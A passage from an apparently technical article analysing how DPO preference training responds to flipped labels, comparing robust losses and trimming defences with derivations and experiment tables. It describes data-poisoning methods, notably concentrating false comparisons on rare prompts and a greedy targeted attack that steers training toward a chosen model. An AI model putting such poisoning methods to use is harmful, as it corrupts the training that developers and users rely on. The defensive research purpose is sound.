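In the example, all n comparisons bear on the same direction. Suppose they belong to a dataset of N comparisons, and the others have nothing to do with this direction. A flip then changes the average gradient by β/N, and the curvature along this direction is (n/N)β²/4. Dividing the gradient change by the curvature cancels N, so the shift is still 4/(βn). A flip on a question that only four comparisons address moves the model as far in a dataset of a million as in a dataset of four. This is why an attacker gains by concentrating false comparisons on rare prompts.

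Comparisons on related questions help, but less so as their overlap with the direction in question falls, because the curvature a comparison adds along a direction is proportional to the square of that overlap. A thousand comparisons whose feature differences have an overlap of 0.1 add only as much curvature as ten that match the direction exactly.

A general guarantee has to hold even in the direction the data cover least. Yang and colleagues show that if the gradient at some target is no larger than e and the loss has curvature of at least m in every direction, training ends within e/m of that target. For unpenalised DPO, m is the product of β², the smallest value of σ(z)σ(−z) that occurs, and the variation of the features in the direction where they vary least. Any of these factors can be small, and σ(z)σ(−z) approaches zero as margins grow.

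Developers can add curvature by penalising movement away from the reference model. For example, the term (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used in their largest tests (160,000 comparisons, β of 1 and λ of 0.001), the estimated effect of flipping one of four comparisons drops from 1 to about 0.006. But the penalty also suppresses the effect of honest comparisons. Four that all agreed would move the margin by only about 0.012 from its value under the reference model.

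Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the parameters move slowly in directions with little curvature. Without the penalty, 100,000 steps of full-data gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 would complete only about 14% of the shift among the four comparisons. The model would learn just as slowly from honest feedback on rare questions.

### One provider, many comparisons

DPO's bound applies to each comparison, so it does not limit a provider who supplies thousands of them. In the log-linear model, the changes to the gradient add up. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If the provider has a consistent aim, the changes point the same way and the sum grows in proportion to their number.

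Suppose 10,000 comparisons bear on a question and are split evenly between two answers. One provider, who supplied 2,000 of the comparisons favoring the first answer, reverses them all. The split becomes 3,000 to 7,000 and the margin moves by 0.85, so the model's predicted share of providers who prefer the first answer falls from 50% to 30%. This happens even though each reversed comparison stays within the limit on its gradient weight.

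The same addition gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues show that the attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels to make the target model the exact result of training, where g is the gradient of the total clean loss at that target. In the example, the bound is 1,000, but the attacker needs 2,000 flips because the bound allows for feature differences of length 2 and those in the example have length 1. A limit on what each person contributes would have to apply to this total.

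### What changes in a deep network

A language model does not compute its log probabilities from a fixed list of features. Training changes the internal features along with everything else, so v no longer stays the same. For any differentiable model, Yang and colleagues give the exact change in the gradient from a flip as

β[∇ log π(a | x) − ∇ log π(b | x)]

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to all the parameters. This expression depends on the current parameters, so the same flip can push harder late in training than at the start, or in another direction, and a developer cannot calculate its effect once in advance.

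Yang and colleagues observed some of this drift in a small neural network with fewer than 300 parameters, trained on top of fixed text features. They ranked comparisons by how much a flip would change the gradient. At the start of training, the top 30% of the ranking contained 40.9% of the comparisons that their simulated attacker had flipped. When they recalculated the ranking late in training, the top 30% contained 41.5% to 45.8% of them, depending on the defence. The drift was modest, but because the text features were fixed, the test provides little evidence about drift in a model that can change all of its layers.

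The gradients are also not guaranteed to stay within a limit, though Fujisawa and colleagues assume they do when proving that DPO's influence is bounded. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words and word fragments), so a long answer can have a much larger gradient than a short one.

The step that uses the Hessian is the least reliable. Its usual justification requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around a single minimum, but the loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so some directions may be flat or curve downwards. If any direction is flat, the Hessian has no inverse, and if any curves downwards, the formula may describe a point where training would never settle. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and a small change early on can lead to a different solution. Even where the formula holds, the full Hessian of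 a model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, so anyone estimating influence at that scale has to approximate it.

The gradient weight does carry over to any differentiable network. The gradient of the DPO loss is still −σ(−z) times the slope of the margin, and the weight σ(−z) cannot exceed 1. The loss function sets this weight directly, while the slope depends on the network and the answers. Replacing DPO's loss with a more robust one can therefore reduce the weight on labels to which the model assigns low probability, but a comparison with a very large slope may still have a large effect.

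## Choosing a loss for randomly mislabelled comparisons

A developer cannot easily control how sharply a network responds to one comparison, but can set the gradient weight by choosing the loss. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several replacements for DPO's weight, σ(−z). Most are designed for random errors, where every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, regardless of the prompt or who provided the label.

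Suppose 90% of honest providers prefer answer A to answer B, and the data contains many comparisons of the two. If someone flips a random 30% of the labels, the share favouring A falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. DPO reproduces the share in the data, so the model predicts 66%. Models trained on the same labels with the other losses predict anywhere from 56% to 100%.

### Correcting for a known error rate

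Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It treats each label as only probably right and mixes the DPO loss for that label with the loss for the opposite one:

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

The gradient weight is σ(−z) − ε. When ε is 0.3, the weight is zero at a margin of 0.85 and negative above that, so training reduces larger margins. This effect, called label smoothing, keeps the model from becoming very confident in any label.

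Conservative DPO does not undo the flips. Under plain DPO with random errors, a comparison pushes towards the truly better answer with weight σ(−z) in a share 1 − ε of cases, and away from it with weight σ(z) in the rest. The average push is

(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) = σ(−z) − ε

which is exactly the weight that conservative DPO gives a clean comparison. In other words, it imitates the effect of random errors on purpose, and on data that already contain such errors the effect occurs twice. In the example, the model learns a share of 56%, further from the truth than DPO's 66%. The smoothing may still help by reducing overfitting, since other researchers have trained reward models with the same loss on noisy data and found it better than the standard one.

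Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label's loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, uses

[−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

and its weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε). (The comparison table in Fujisawa and colleagues prints conservative DPO with this minus sign, as does their appendix. Chowdhury and colleagues give the plus sign, which is what label smoothing requires. The misprint does not affect the conclusion that conservative DPO is not redescending, because the weight tends to 1 − ε at very negative margins with either sign.)

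With ε at 0.3, rDPO adds 0.75 to the weight of every comparison. A label that the model strongly disagrees with, at a margin of −4, gets a weight of 1.73, compared with 0.98 under DPO. This looks like the opposite of robustness, but correct labels gain the same 0.75 and there are more of them. Take a pair for which the model favours the truly better answer by a margin of 4. Of the labels on such pairs, 70% are correct and push towards that answer with a weight of 0.768, while 30% are flipped and push away with a weight of 1.732. The net push is

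0.7 × 0.768 − 0.3 × 1.732 = 0.018

which is the weight that DPO would give the pair if every label were correct. The same cancellation happens at every margin, so rDPO has the same average gradient as DPO on clean data. In the example it learns the correct share, 90%.

The cancellation only holds on average, over many comparisons about the same question. For a single comparison, rDPO's weight never falls below 0.75, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. A large model that can fit each comparison separately will raise the margin for false labels as readily as for true ones.

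Subtracting one loss from another also adds noise. From the variance that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, the random flip gives one comparison's loss a standard deviation of about 4.6 at a margin of 4 and an ε of 0.3, although the clean loss there is only 0.018. For log-linear models, they prove that the error in the parameters is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

with d parameters and n comparisons. At an ε of 0.3, the first factor is 2.5, so a developer needs 6.25 times as much data to get the same bound as with clean labels. At 0.4, it is 25 times as much.

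The method also requires the error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows it, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. It is safer to guess too low than too high. In the example, a developer who assumed 20% errors would learn a share of 77%. One who assumed 40% would be training towards a share of 130%, which is impossible, so the margin would grow without limit.

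### Capping the weight

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do without a common error rate. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels are sound and a few are outliers. It gives each comparison its own slack δ, a number that training may add to the margin to explain away a label that does not fit, at a price of λ per unit:

−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|

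The best slack has a simple formula, max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0). Whenever it is positive, z + δ equals log(1/λ − 1), and the gradient weight σ(−(z + δ)) equals λ. The weight is therefore

min(σ(−z), λ)

This has the same shape as the pull in Huber's loss, but the change is much smaller. Huber capped the pull of a squared loss, which had no limit, whereas DPO's weight is already capped at 1 and R3M only lowers the cap to λ. With λ at 0.5, the model in the example learns a share of 74%, about a third of the way from DPO's share to the true one. On clean data it would slightly overstate the majority's share, at 94%.

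Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of the order of

(s + m) / n

where s is the number of false labels, m the number of prompt-answer pairs and n the number of comparisons. The error vanishes as the data grow only if the false labels become an ever smaller share of them, so a constant 30% could leave a constant error. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to the ordinary loss. It sets the price of slack to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to a λ of 1 in the formula above. At that price the slack is always zero, and the method reduces to standard training.

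The experiments, in which λ was tuned, are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues corrupted the comparisons for three simulated robots in three ways, each at three strengths, and R3M beat the ordinary loss on average score in 26 of the 27 settings. The largest gain was on a hopping robot with heavy random noise, where the score relative to training on the true reward rose from 0.36 to 0.65. R3M helped much less when the flipped labels were on the clearest pairs. With a quarter of the labels flipped in this way, neither method scored above 0.26 on any robot.

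They also trained Llama-2 7B on two public data sets without adding any errors, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the reference model. R3M raised the win rate over DPO's from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF dialogues, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. With 800 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.7 percentage points on each rate, so these gains are suggestive but not conclusive. A simpler method, though one that takes more compute, was to train with DPO, delete the comparisons that fitted poorly and train again. This did about as well as R3M on the summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on the dialogues (55.1%). R3M also outperformed DPO when 10% and 20% of the comparisons were flipped at random.

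### Letting the weight fall to zero

A redescending loss goes further than a cap by removing the influence of labels that are sufficiently improbable under the model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO ("Distributionally Robustifying DPO"). They began by flipping labels in a task where GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone. DPO learned more slowly with 10% and 30% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore its performance, although it had helped when the reference model's training data included low-quality answers.

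The name Dr. DPO refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of its data within some distance of the original. Applied to false labels, that would be harmful, since the least favourable reweighting emphasises the comparisons that fit worst. Wu and colleagues describe their method in terms of the worst case, but their formula does the reverse and selects the reweighting under which the model fits best. The resulting loss is

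−β′ log mean[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

where the mean covers all comparisons and β′ is a new setting, unrelated to DPO's β. The gradient weight is

σ(−z) · σ(z)^(1/β′) / mean[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

As a label becomes less plausible, σ(z) tends to zero, and so does the weight. A smaller β′ makes the weight fall sooner, and a very large β′ restores DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless classify Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, because of one step in their appendix. When they define the influence of flipped comparisons, they compute the mean in the denominator over the flipped comparisons alone. If all of these become implausible together, the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate, so the weight does not vanish. But the gradient formula in the same proof uses the mean over the whole data set, as Wu and colleagues do. An influence function describes the limit as the corrupted share tends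 to zero, where that mean depends only on clean comparisons and stays well above zero. The denominator is also the same for every comparison, so it cannot change the point at which their gradients cancel. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending, under the same assumptions that Fujisawa and colleagues make for their own method.

That method, Hölder-DPO, starts from the fact that DPO fits the model to the data by minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with the density power divergence, a measure that robust statisticians introduced in 1998. They show that the influence of a flipped comparison is then proportional to

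σ(z)^γ · σ(−z)

where γ is a setting that controls how quickly the method discounts implausible labels. This is the shape of Dr. DPO's weight with γ equal to 1/β′.

The loss that they actually train with is slightly different. For one comparison it is

−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ)

and differentiating it gives a weight of

γ(1 + γ) · σ(z)^γ · σ(−z)²

The extra factor of σ(−z) appears because the exact divergence includes a sum over all possible data, which they approximate using only the comparisons in the data set. They acknowledge that this approximation is coarse. The weight still falls to zero at very negative margins, so the trained loss is redescending too.

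With γ at 1, this loss is, apart from a constant, (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of the probability that the model gives to the label. Like DPO's loss, it is lowest when the model's probability matches the share in the data, so in the example the model learns the same 66% as with DPO. A redescending weight is therefore not enough to undo random flips on a question with many comparisons.

The default setting, γ = 2, behaves differently. If ℓ(z) stands for the loss of a comparison, then ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is −1 at every margin. Random flips therefore change the average loss to

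(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) − ε

which is a scaled and shifted copy of the clean loss with its minimum in the same place. No one needs to know ε, so long as it is below one half. Dr. DPO has the same property when β′ is 1, because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1.

The drawback is that neither loss reflects how strong a preference is. Both push the margin up without limit whether 66% or 90% of the labels favour A, and the model moves towards certainty. Under DPO, honest disagreement holds margins down, which helps keep the model near the reference model. A developer who chooses one of these settings has to rely on early stopping or an added penalty instead.

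An experiment by Fujisawa and colleagues fits this analysis. They used the same film review task, with 40% of the labels flipped, and measured the average score that a sentiment classifier gave the trained model's reviews. The score was 0.898 with γ at 1 and 0.942 with γ at 2. It changed less at higher values, and was 0.956 with γ at 6 and 0.947 with γ at 8.

### Estimating how reliable each label is

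Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, return to the idea of an error rate, but have the training process estimate it. Each provider has a reliability η, the chance that a label from that provider is correct. For each label, the method works out the probability w that it is correct, given the provider's reliability and the model's current view of the two answers:

w = ησ(z) / [ησ(z) + (1 − η)σ(−z)]

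Suppose a provider who is 90% reliable picks an answer that the model gives only a 5% chance of being preferred. The label then has a 32% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 11% if the provider is 70% reliable.

Training alternates between updating the model, using w as the degree of trust in each label, and setting each provider's reliability to the average w of that provider's labels. In practice, a running average over small batches replaces the full calculation. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, which statisticians have applied to unreliable observers since the 1970s.

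The gradient weight is w − σ(z). Conservative DPO has the same form with w fixed at 1 − ε, so RE-PO is in effect label smoothing with a different amount for each label. When w is computed from the current model and η is above one half, w is larger than σ(z), so a very low w shrinks the push towards the recorded answer almost to nothing but does not reverse it. The push reverses only for a provider whose estimated reliability has fallen below one half, because that provider's labels then count as evidence for the opposite answer. Cao and colleagues' claim that a very low w reverses the direction of training towards the true preference is therefore not quite right here.

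If RE-PO uses the true reliability of 70%, it learns the correct share of 90% in the example. Estimating the reliability is harder, because a split of 66% to 34% fits a reliability of 70% with a true share of 90% and a reliability of 100% with a true share of 66% equally well. To tell them apart, the method needs different questions and a model that constrains the answers across them. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method treat wrong labels as reliable. In a test with a small Qwen model and artificial errors, the estimated reliabilities followed the true ones closely, both for a single simulated annotator and for two of differing quality.

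### Every loss starts out blind

The table gives the weights for ε = 0.3 and γ = 1, and the share that each loss learns in the example. Only the proportions within a row affect where training converges, since the learning rate can make up for a difference in scale.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 | Share learned (truth: 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 66% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 56% |
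| rDPO | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 90% |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 74% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before dividing by the mean | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | tends to 100% |
| Hölder-DPO, influence formula | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | – |
| Hölder-DPO, trained loss | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 66% |
| RE-PO, η fixed at 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 90% |

The middle column describes the start of training. DPO measures margins relative to the reference model, so every margin starts at 0, even if the model already writes good answers and could in principle detect a bad label. Each loss therefore gives false labels the same weight as true ones at this point. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the correct labels outweigh the false ones only because there are more of them, and the net gradient is 40% of what the same loss would produce on clean data.

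As training continues, comparisons with true labels tend to acquire positive margins, and those with false labels negative ones. A loss can distinguish the two only after this happens. DPO gives the false labels more weight, up to 0.98 against 0.02 for true ones. Dr. DPO with β′ at 1 gives equal weight to margins equally far from zero. This removes the advantage that DPO gives to false labels but does not favour true ones, so the majority determines the outcome. Hölder-DPO needs a γ above 2 to give a false label at a margin of −4 less weight than a true one at 4.

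A redescending loss therefore amplifies whatever the model learns first. This helps when most of the labels on a question are honest. In the earlier example, however, a saboteur left only 35% of the labels on medicines favouring the better answer. DPO would learn to give that answer a probability of 35%, while Dr. DPO with β′ at 1 would push the probability towards zero and discard the honest labels as implausible. At lower values of β′, the model may learn the worse answer even when most labels are honest. With β′ at 0.5 and 66% of the labels favouring A, a model that starts by giving A a probability below 34% will settle on B.

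The margins must also grow large before the weights differ much. With β at 0.1, a margin of −4 means the log odds between the two answers have moved by 40 since training began. The log odds can move that far when answers are long, because their log probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens, but a short training run may end before many comparisons reach margins that large.

### Tests with random errors

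Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO withstood random flips better than DPO or conservative DPO on the film review task and on HH-RLHF. It did less well in later comparisons by other researchers. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. Cao and colleagues used data that other researchers had generated from UltraFeedback prompts, and added no errors to it. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that reports a win rate adjusted for answer length. The table gives win rates in percent, not comparable between the two studies.

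| Loss | Ministral-8B, 40% flipped | NeMo-12B, 40% flipped | Mistral-7B, no added errors | Llama-3-8B, no added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| Conservative DPO | – | – | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 | – | – |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| RE-PO | – | – | 35.5 | 44.1 |

rDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO in both studies, and clearly worse on Llama-3-8B. Noise in its updates may be the reason. With ε set to 0.4, it adds 2 to every weight, so the small differences that carry information are mixed with large updates that have to cancel out. A language model that sees each pair only once or a few times has little opportunity to average them out.

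Hölder-DPO scored about 5 points higher than DPO with 40% of the labels flipped. In another test on two smaller models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, with 0% to 40% of the labels flipped, it had the highest win rate of the losses compared. It also beat Dr. DPO throughout. Both losses are redescending, so that property cannot explain the difference. How quickly each loss reduces a label's influence may matter more.

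These tests suit redescending losses, because pushing the model towards certainty does little harm where one answer is plainly better. For the film reviews, a classifier ranked every pair, and Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. In the test on the smaller models, GPT-4 had written the preferred answers. Without added errors, Hölder-DPO was 1.6 points ahead of DPO on Mistral-7B and 1.5 points behind on Llama-3-8B. Fujisawa and colleagues expect simpler methods such as DPO to do better on clean data.

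RE-PO has the best results in the last two columns, but its advantage depends on tuning. The 7-point gain on Mistral-7B came with an initial reliability of 0.9 and a particular speed for updating it. When Cao and colleagues changed one of these settings at a time, the gain ranged from 1.6 to 4.9 points. They also applied RE-PO to three other training objectives and usually improved them. However, plain label smoothing had a higher length-adjusted win rate than RE-PO for two combinations of objective and model.

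In those runs, the data did not record who had supplied each label, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability for everyone. Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people, so RE-PO could estimate each person's reliability separately. It outperformed DPO by 3.0 points on Mistral-7B and 4.4 on Llama-3-8B. Most people had high estimated reliability, and a minority had low. A low score shows that someone often disagrees with the model, which could be due to carelessness or an uncommon but sincere taste.

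## Defending against labels flipped on purpose

A correction designed for random errors may fail against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, because the attacker has no reason to spread the flips evenly. Losses that discount implausible labels may also fail, because they only work if the model learns the honest preference before the false one. Yang and colleagues propose a defence that relies on neither condition. Before training, it ranks the comparisons by how much damage flipping each one could do, then deletes or discounts the most dangerous ones, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

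### Deleting the most dangerous comparisons

In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the gradient by β times the feature difference v. The impact of a comparison is the length of that change:

s = β‖v‖

The length doesn't depend on which answer is labelled better, so the developer can calculate every impact without knowing which labels are false. The impact is close to zero for two nearly identical answers and large for a careful explanation paired with a page of nonsense.

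The developer also has to choose K, an upper limit on the number of false labels. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the largest impacts and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Many of the deleted comparisons will be honest, and some will be among the most informative, because their answers differ the most. Soft-Trim-K keeps them all but gives the comparison ranked r, for ranks 1 to K, a weight of

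exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

This weighting is almost the same as Trim-K when τ is very small and almost the same as DPO when τ is very large. The main experiment used a K of 48,000 and a τ of 20,000, which gave the top comparison a weight of 0.09, the one at rank 24,000 a weight of 0.30, and the one at rank 48,000 and all those below it a weight of almost 1.

### A guarantee that does not show an improvement

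Yang and colleagues compare the gradient that a defended model follows on attacked data with the gradient that DPO would follow on clean data. Part of the difference is clean bias, the effect of deleting K comparisons even if every label is true. The rest comes from false labels among the comparisons that remain. If there are N comparisons and δ is the largest impact left after trimming, then

difference ≤ clean bias + Kδ/(N − K)

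The second term describes an attacker who flips K of the remaining comparisons, each with an impact of at most δ. The inequality holds for every choice of K or fewer flips, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

The exact clean bias depends on the true labels, which the developer does not have. Yang and colleagues therefore derive a limit that needs only the impacts. If S is the sum of the K largest impacts, the clean bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N, so the whole difference is at most

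(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

Without any defence, K flips can change DPO's average gradient by at most S/N. The limit for Trim-K is S/N plus terms that cannot be negative, so it is never lower than the limit for undefended DPO. The same is true for Soft-Trim-K. The closed-form guarantee therefore limits the damage but does not show that trimming reduces it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 2, the others have an impact of 0.5, and K is 100. The limit for undefended DPO is 0.2. Trimming reduces the attacker's part to 0.056 but adds a clean bias of up to 0.25, so the total limit rises to 0.306.

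That limit on the clean bias is pessimistic because it assumes that every honest comparison pushes with full weight in the worst possible direction. Deleting a comparison removes a push of σ(−z)βv, which at a margin of 0 is half the change a flip would cause. Pushes in different directions also partly cancel. If the deleted comparisons had the same average gradient as the rest, the clean bias would be zero, and trimming would cut the worst case from 0.2 to 0.056. But trimming can also increase the attacker's part. If all 1,000 comparisons had an impact of 1, the attacker's part would rise from 0.1 to 0.111, because the same 100 flips would be averaged over only 900 comparisons.

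As before, dividing the limit on the gradient by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on the parameters. This limit holds for any number of training steps, provided that training stays within a distance R of the reference model. However, trimming deletes the comparisons with the longest feature differences, which contribute the most curvature at a given margin. The model can therefore move further in response to the same change in the gradient. The quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² can make up for the lost curvature, but it can add up to λR to the clean bias.

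### Three ways to flip 48,000 labels

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues took 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies. A small text-embedding model turned each answer, together with its prompt, into 384 features, and they trained a log-linear model on these with β set to 1. They then flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. The first attack chose labels at random, the top-impact attack chose the 48,000 comparisons with the largest impacts, and the third was a targeted attack from their earlier work.

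The targeted attack starts from a model that the attacker wants training to produce. Here the target was as far from the reference model as the cleanly trained model, but in the opposite direction. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs flips whose changes βv add up to cancel the clean gradient at the target. Yang and colleagues point out that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their attack builds the set one flip at a time, each time choosing the comparison whose βv lines up most closely with the change still needed. After 48,000 flips, the change still needed was 9% of its original size. This method doesn't guarantee the best set of flips, so a better attack may exist.

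When the attacker's target is the mirror image of the clean model, a comparison with gradient weight σ(−z) at the clean model has weight σ(z) at the target, and the two weights add up to 1. The gradient on the clean data is zero at the clean model, so at the target it equals −β times the sum of all the feature differences in the data. The attacker must therefore flip comparisons whose feature differences add up to that same sum, which reverses the total for the whole dataset. Fewer than half the labels are enough because honest feature differences point in many directions and largely cancel, while the attacker can choose ones that point the same way.

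To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues took 5,000 held-out prompts and paired each with 100 candidate answers, 98 of them drawn at random from the answers in the training data. They calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the cleanly trained DPO model and each model trained on attacked data. A divergence of 0 means the two models behave identically on these candidates. The divergence does not measure the quality of the answers.

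The comparison included rDPO, given the true corrupted share of 30%, and Dr. DPO, with β′ set to 1. It also included Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced both for a different problem. In the table, "penalty" means the quadratic penalty above with λ set to 0.001. In the first column, the developer knows there is no attack and sets K and ε to 0.

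| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
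| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KL-DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

### Why the best loss becomes the worst

Under random flips, rDPO diverges from the clean model a quarter as much as DPO does, but under the targeted attack it diverges nearly four times as much. Both results occur because rDPO adds 0.75 to the weight of every comparison when ε is 0.3. In a log-linear model, this added weight produces a steady push in the direction of the average recorded feature difference. At the start of training, it makes the total push 2.5 times as strong as DPO's.

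Random flips shrink that average to 40% of its honest length without changing its direction, so rDPO can restore it by multiplying by 2.5. The targeted attack approximately reverses the average, so the same multiplication amplifies the push in the attacker's direction. The attacker's target was a parameter distance of 40.3 from the clean model. DPO ended up 30.7 from the clean model, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended up between 54 and 58 away, further than the attacker had aimed for.

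Dr. DPO overshoots for another reason. Under DPO, the labels that the model disagrees with have a stronger opposing effect as the model moves, which slows it down. Dr. DPO with β′ at 1 lacks this effect, so the model keeps moving in whatever direction the data favoured at the start. That also explains why Dr. DPO does worse than DPO under random flips, where it can carry the model past the clean solution. By the same reasoning, it should miss the clean solution when there is no attack, so the reported divergence of about 0 for that case is puzzling.

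Trim-K does best under the top-impact attack because the attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. Its only remaining error is the 0.018 that it incurs even on clean data. Soft-Trim-K leaves the flipped comparisons with about 14% of the total weight, compared with 30% under DPO, and its score falls between those of Trim-K and DPO. Under rDPO and Dr. DPO, the flipped labels again have disproportionate influence because they have the longest feature differences. DPO ended up 25.2 from the clean model in this test, although the reference model it started from was only about 20 away. The flips had probably reversed the overall direction here too, which would explain why rDPO and Dr. DPO made things worse.

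The targeted attack chose its flips by direction, so only 42% of them were in the top 48,000 comparisons by impact. Trim-K deleted 20,232 flipped comparisons and 27,768 honest ones, and 25% of the remaining data was still corrupted. Trimming also reduced the curvature, which may have let the surviving flips move the model further. Consistent with this, trimming made things worse on its own but helped slightly once the penalty had restored some curvature. The score was 0.118 with both and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

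Yang and colleagues checked that the ranking itself contributed to this gain. When they deleted the same number of comparisons at random, leaving out those with zero impact, the divergence under the targeted attack was 0.009 higher than when they deleted by impact. On clean data and under random flips, random deletion was slightly better.

The improvement over DPO looks less impressive when measured by distance between parameters. The reference model was halfway between the clean model and the target, about 20.2 from each. Trim-K with the penalty ended up 21.2 from the clean model, so by this measure, not training at all would have been slightly better.

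### Training for a different population

The lowest score under the targeted attack, 0.103, belongs to Wasserstein DPO, a method that was not designed to resist false labels. Xu and colleagues were concerned that the people who supply the comparisons may differ from the people who later use the model. If most of the first group prefer short answers and most of the second prefer long ones, a model can fit its training data perfectly and still disappoint its users. They therefore train against the least favourable data distribution D within a distance ρ of the actual one, P:

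minimise over θ the largest average loss under any D with distance(D, P) ≤ ρ

Wasserstein DPO measures the distance between two distributions by how far the data points must move to turn one into the other, and KL-DPO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both methods are distributionally robust optimisation in its usual sense, unlike Dr. DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model and tested them on other objectives, where both methods beat DPO.

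*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies the same idea to a change in the prompts. For each small batch of comparisons, the method finds the weights that make the loss as large as possible, with a limit on the share of the weight that can move (the total variation distance). In a batch of 100 with a limit of 0.1, the ten comparisons that fit best would lose all their weight, and the one that fits worst would end up with 11% of the total. In the paper's tests, this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data, especially on reasoning tasks.

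The developer may want this extra weight if the worst-fitting comparison comes from an under-represented group of users, but if a saboteur flipped the label, it has eleven times its normal influence. A redescending loss would discount the comparison in either case. Both types of method weight a label only by how badly it fits, so the developer has to decide in advance whether badly fitting labels are more likely to be neglected preferences or false reports.

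Worst-case training might therefore be expected to amplify an attack, but neither method did so in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Their version of Wasserstein DPO adds a penalty of

2ρβ²σ(−z)²‖θ − θ_ref‖²

to each comparison's loss, with ρ at 0.01. At a margin of 0, this is the same as the quadratic penalty with λ at 0.01, ten times the strength used for the trimming methods. Their version of KL-DPO multiplies each comparison's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with its loss, up to a cap of 10. A label that the model disagrees with by a margin of 0.1 then gets 7.4 times the weight of one that it agrees with by the same margin. As soon as the model starts to follow the majority, the minority pushes back much harder.

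Both methods probably kept the model close to where it started. Wasserstein DPO scored between 0.096 and 0.103 in every column, including the one with no attack. A model that learned nothing from the labels would score the same in every column, which suggests that Wasserstein DPO resisted the attack mainly by learning little from any labels, flipped or not. A smaller ρ would let it learn more, but might also make it more vulnerable to the attack.

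### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses

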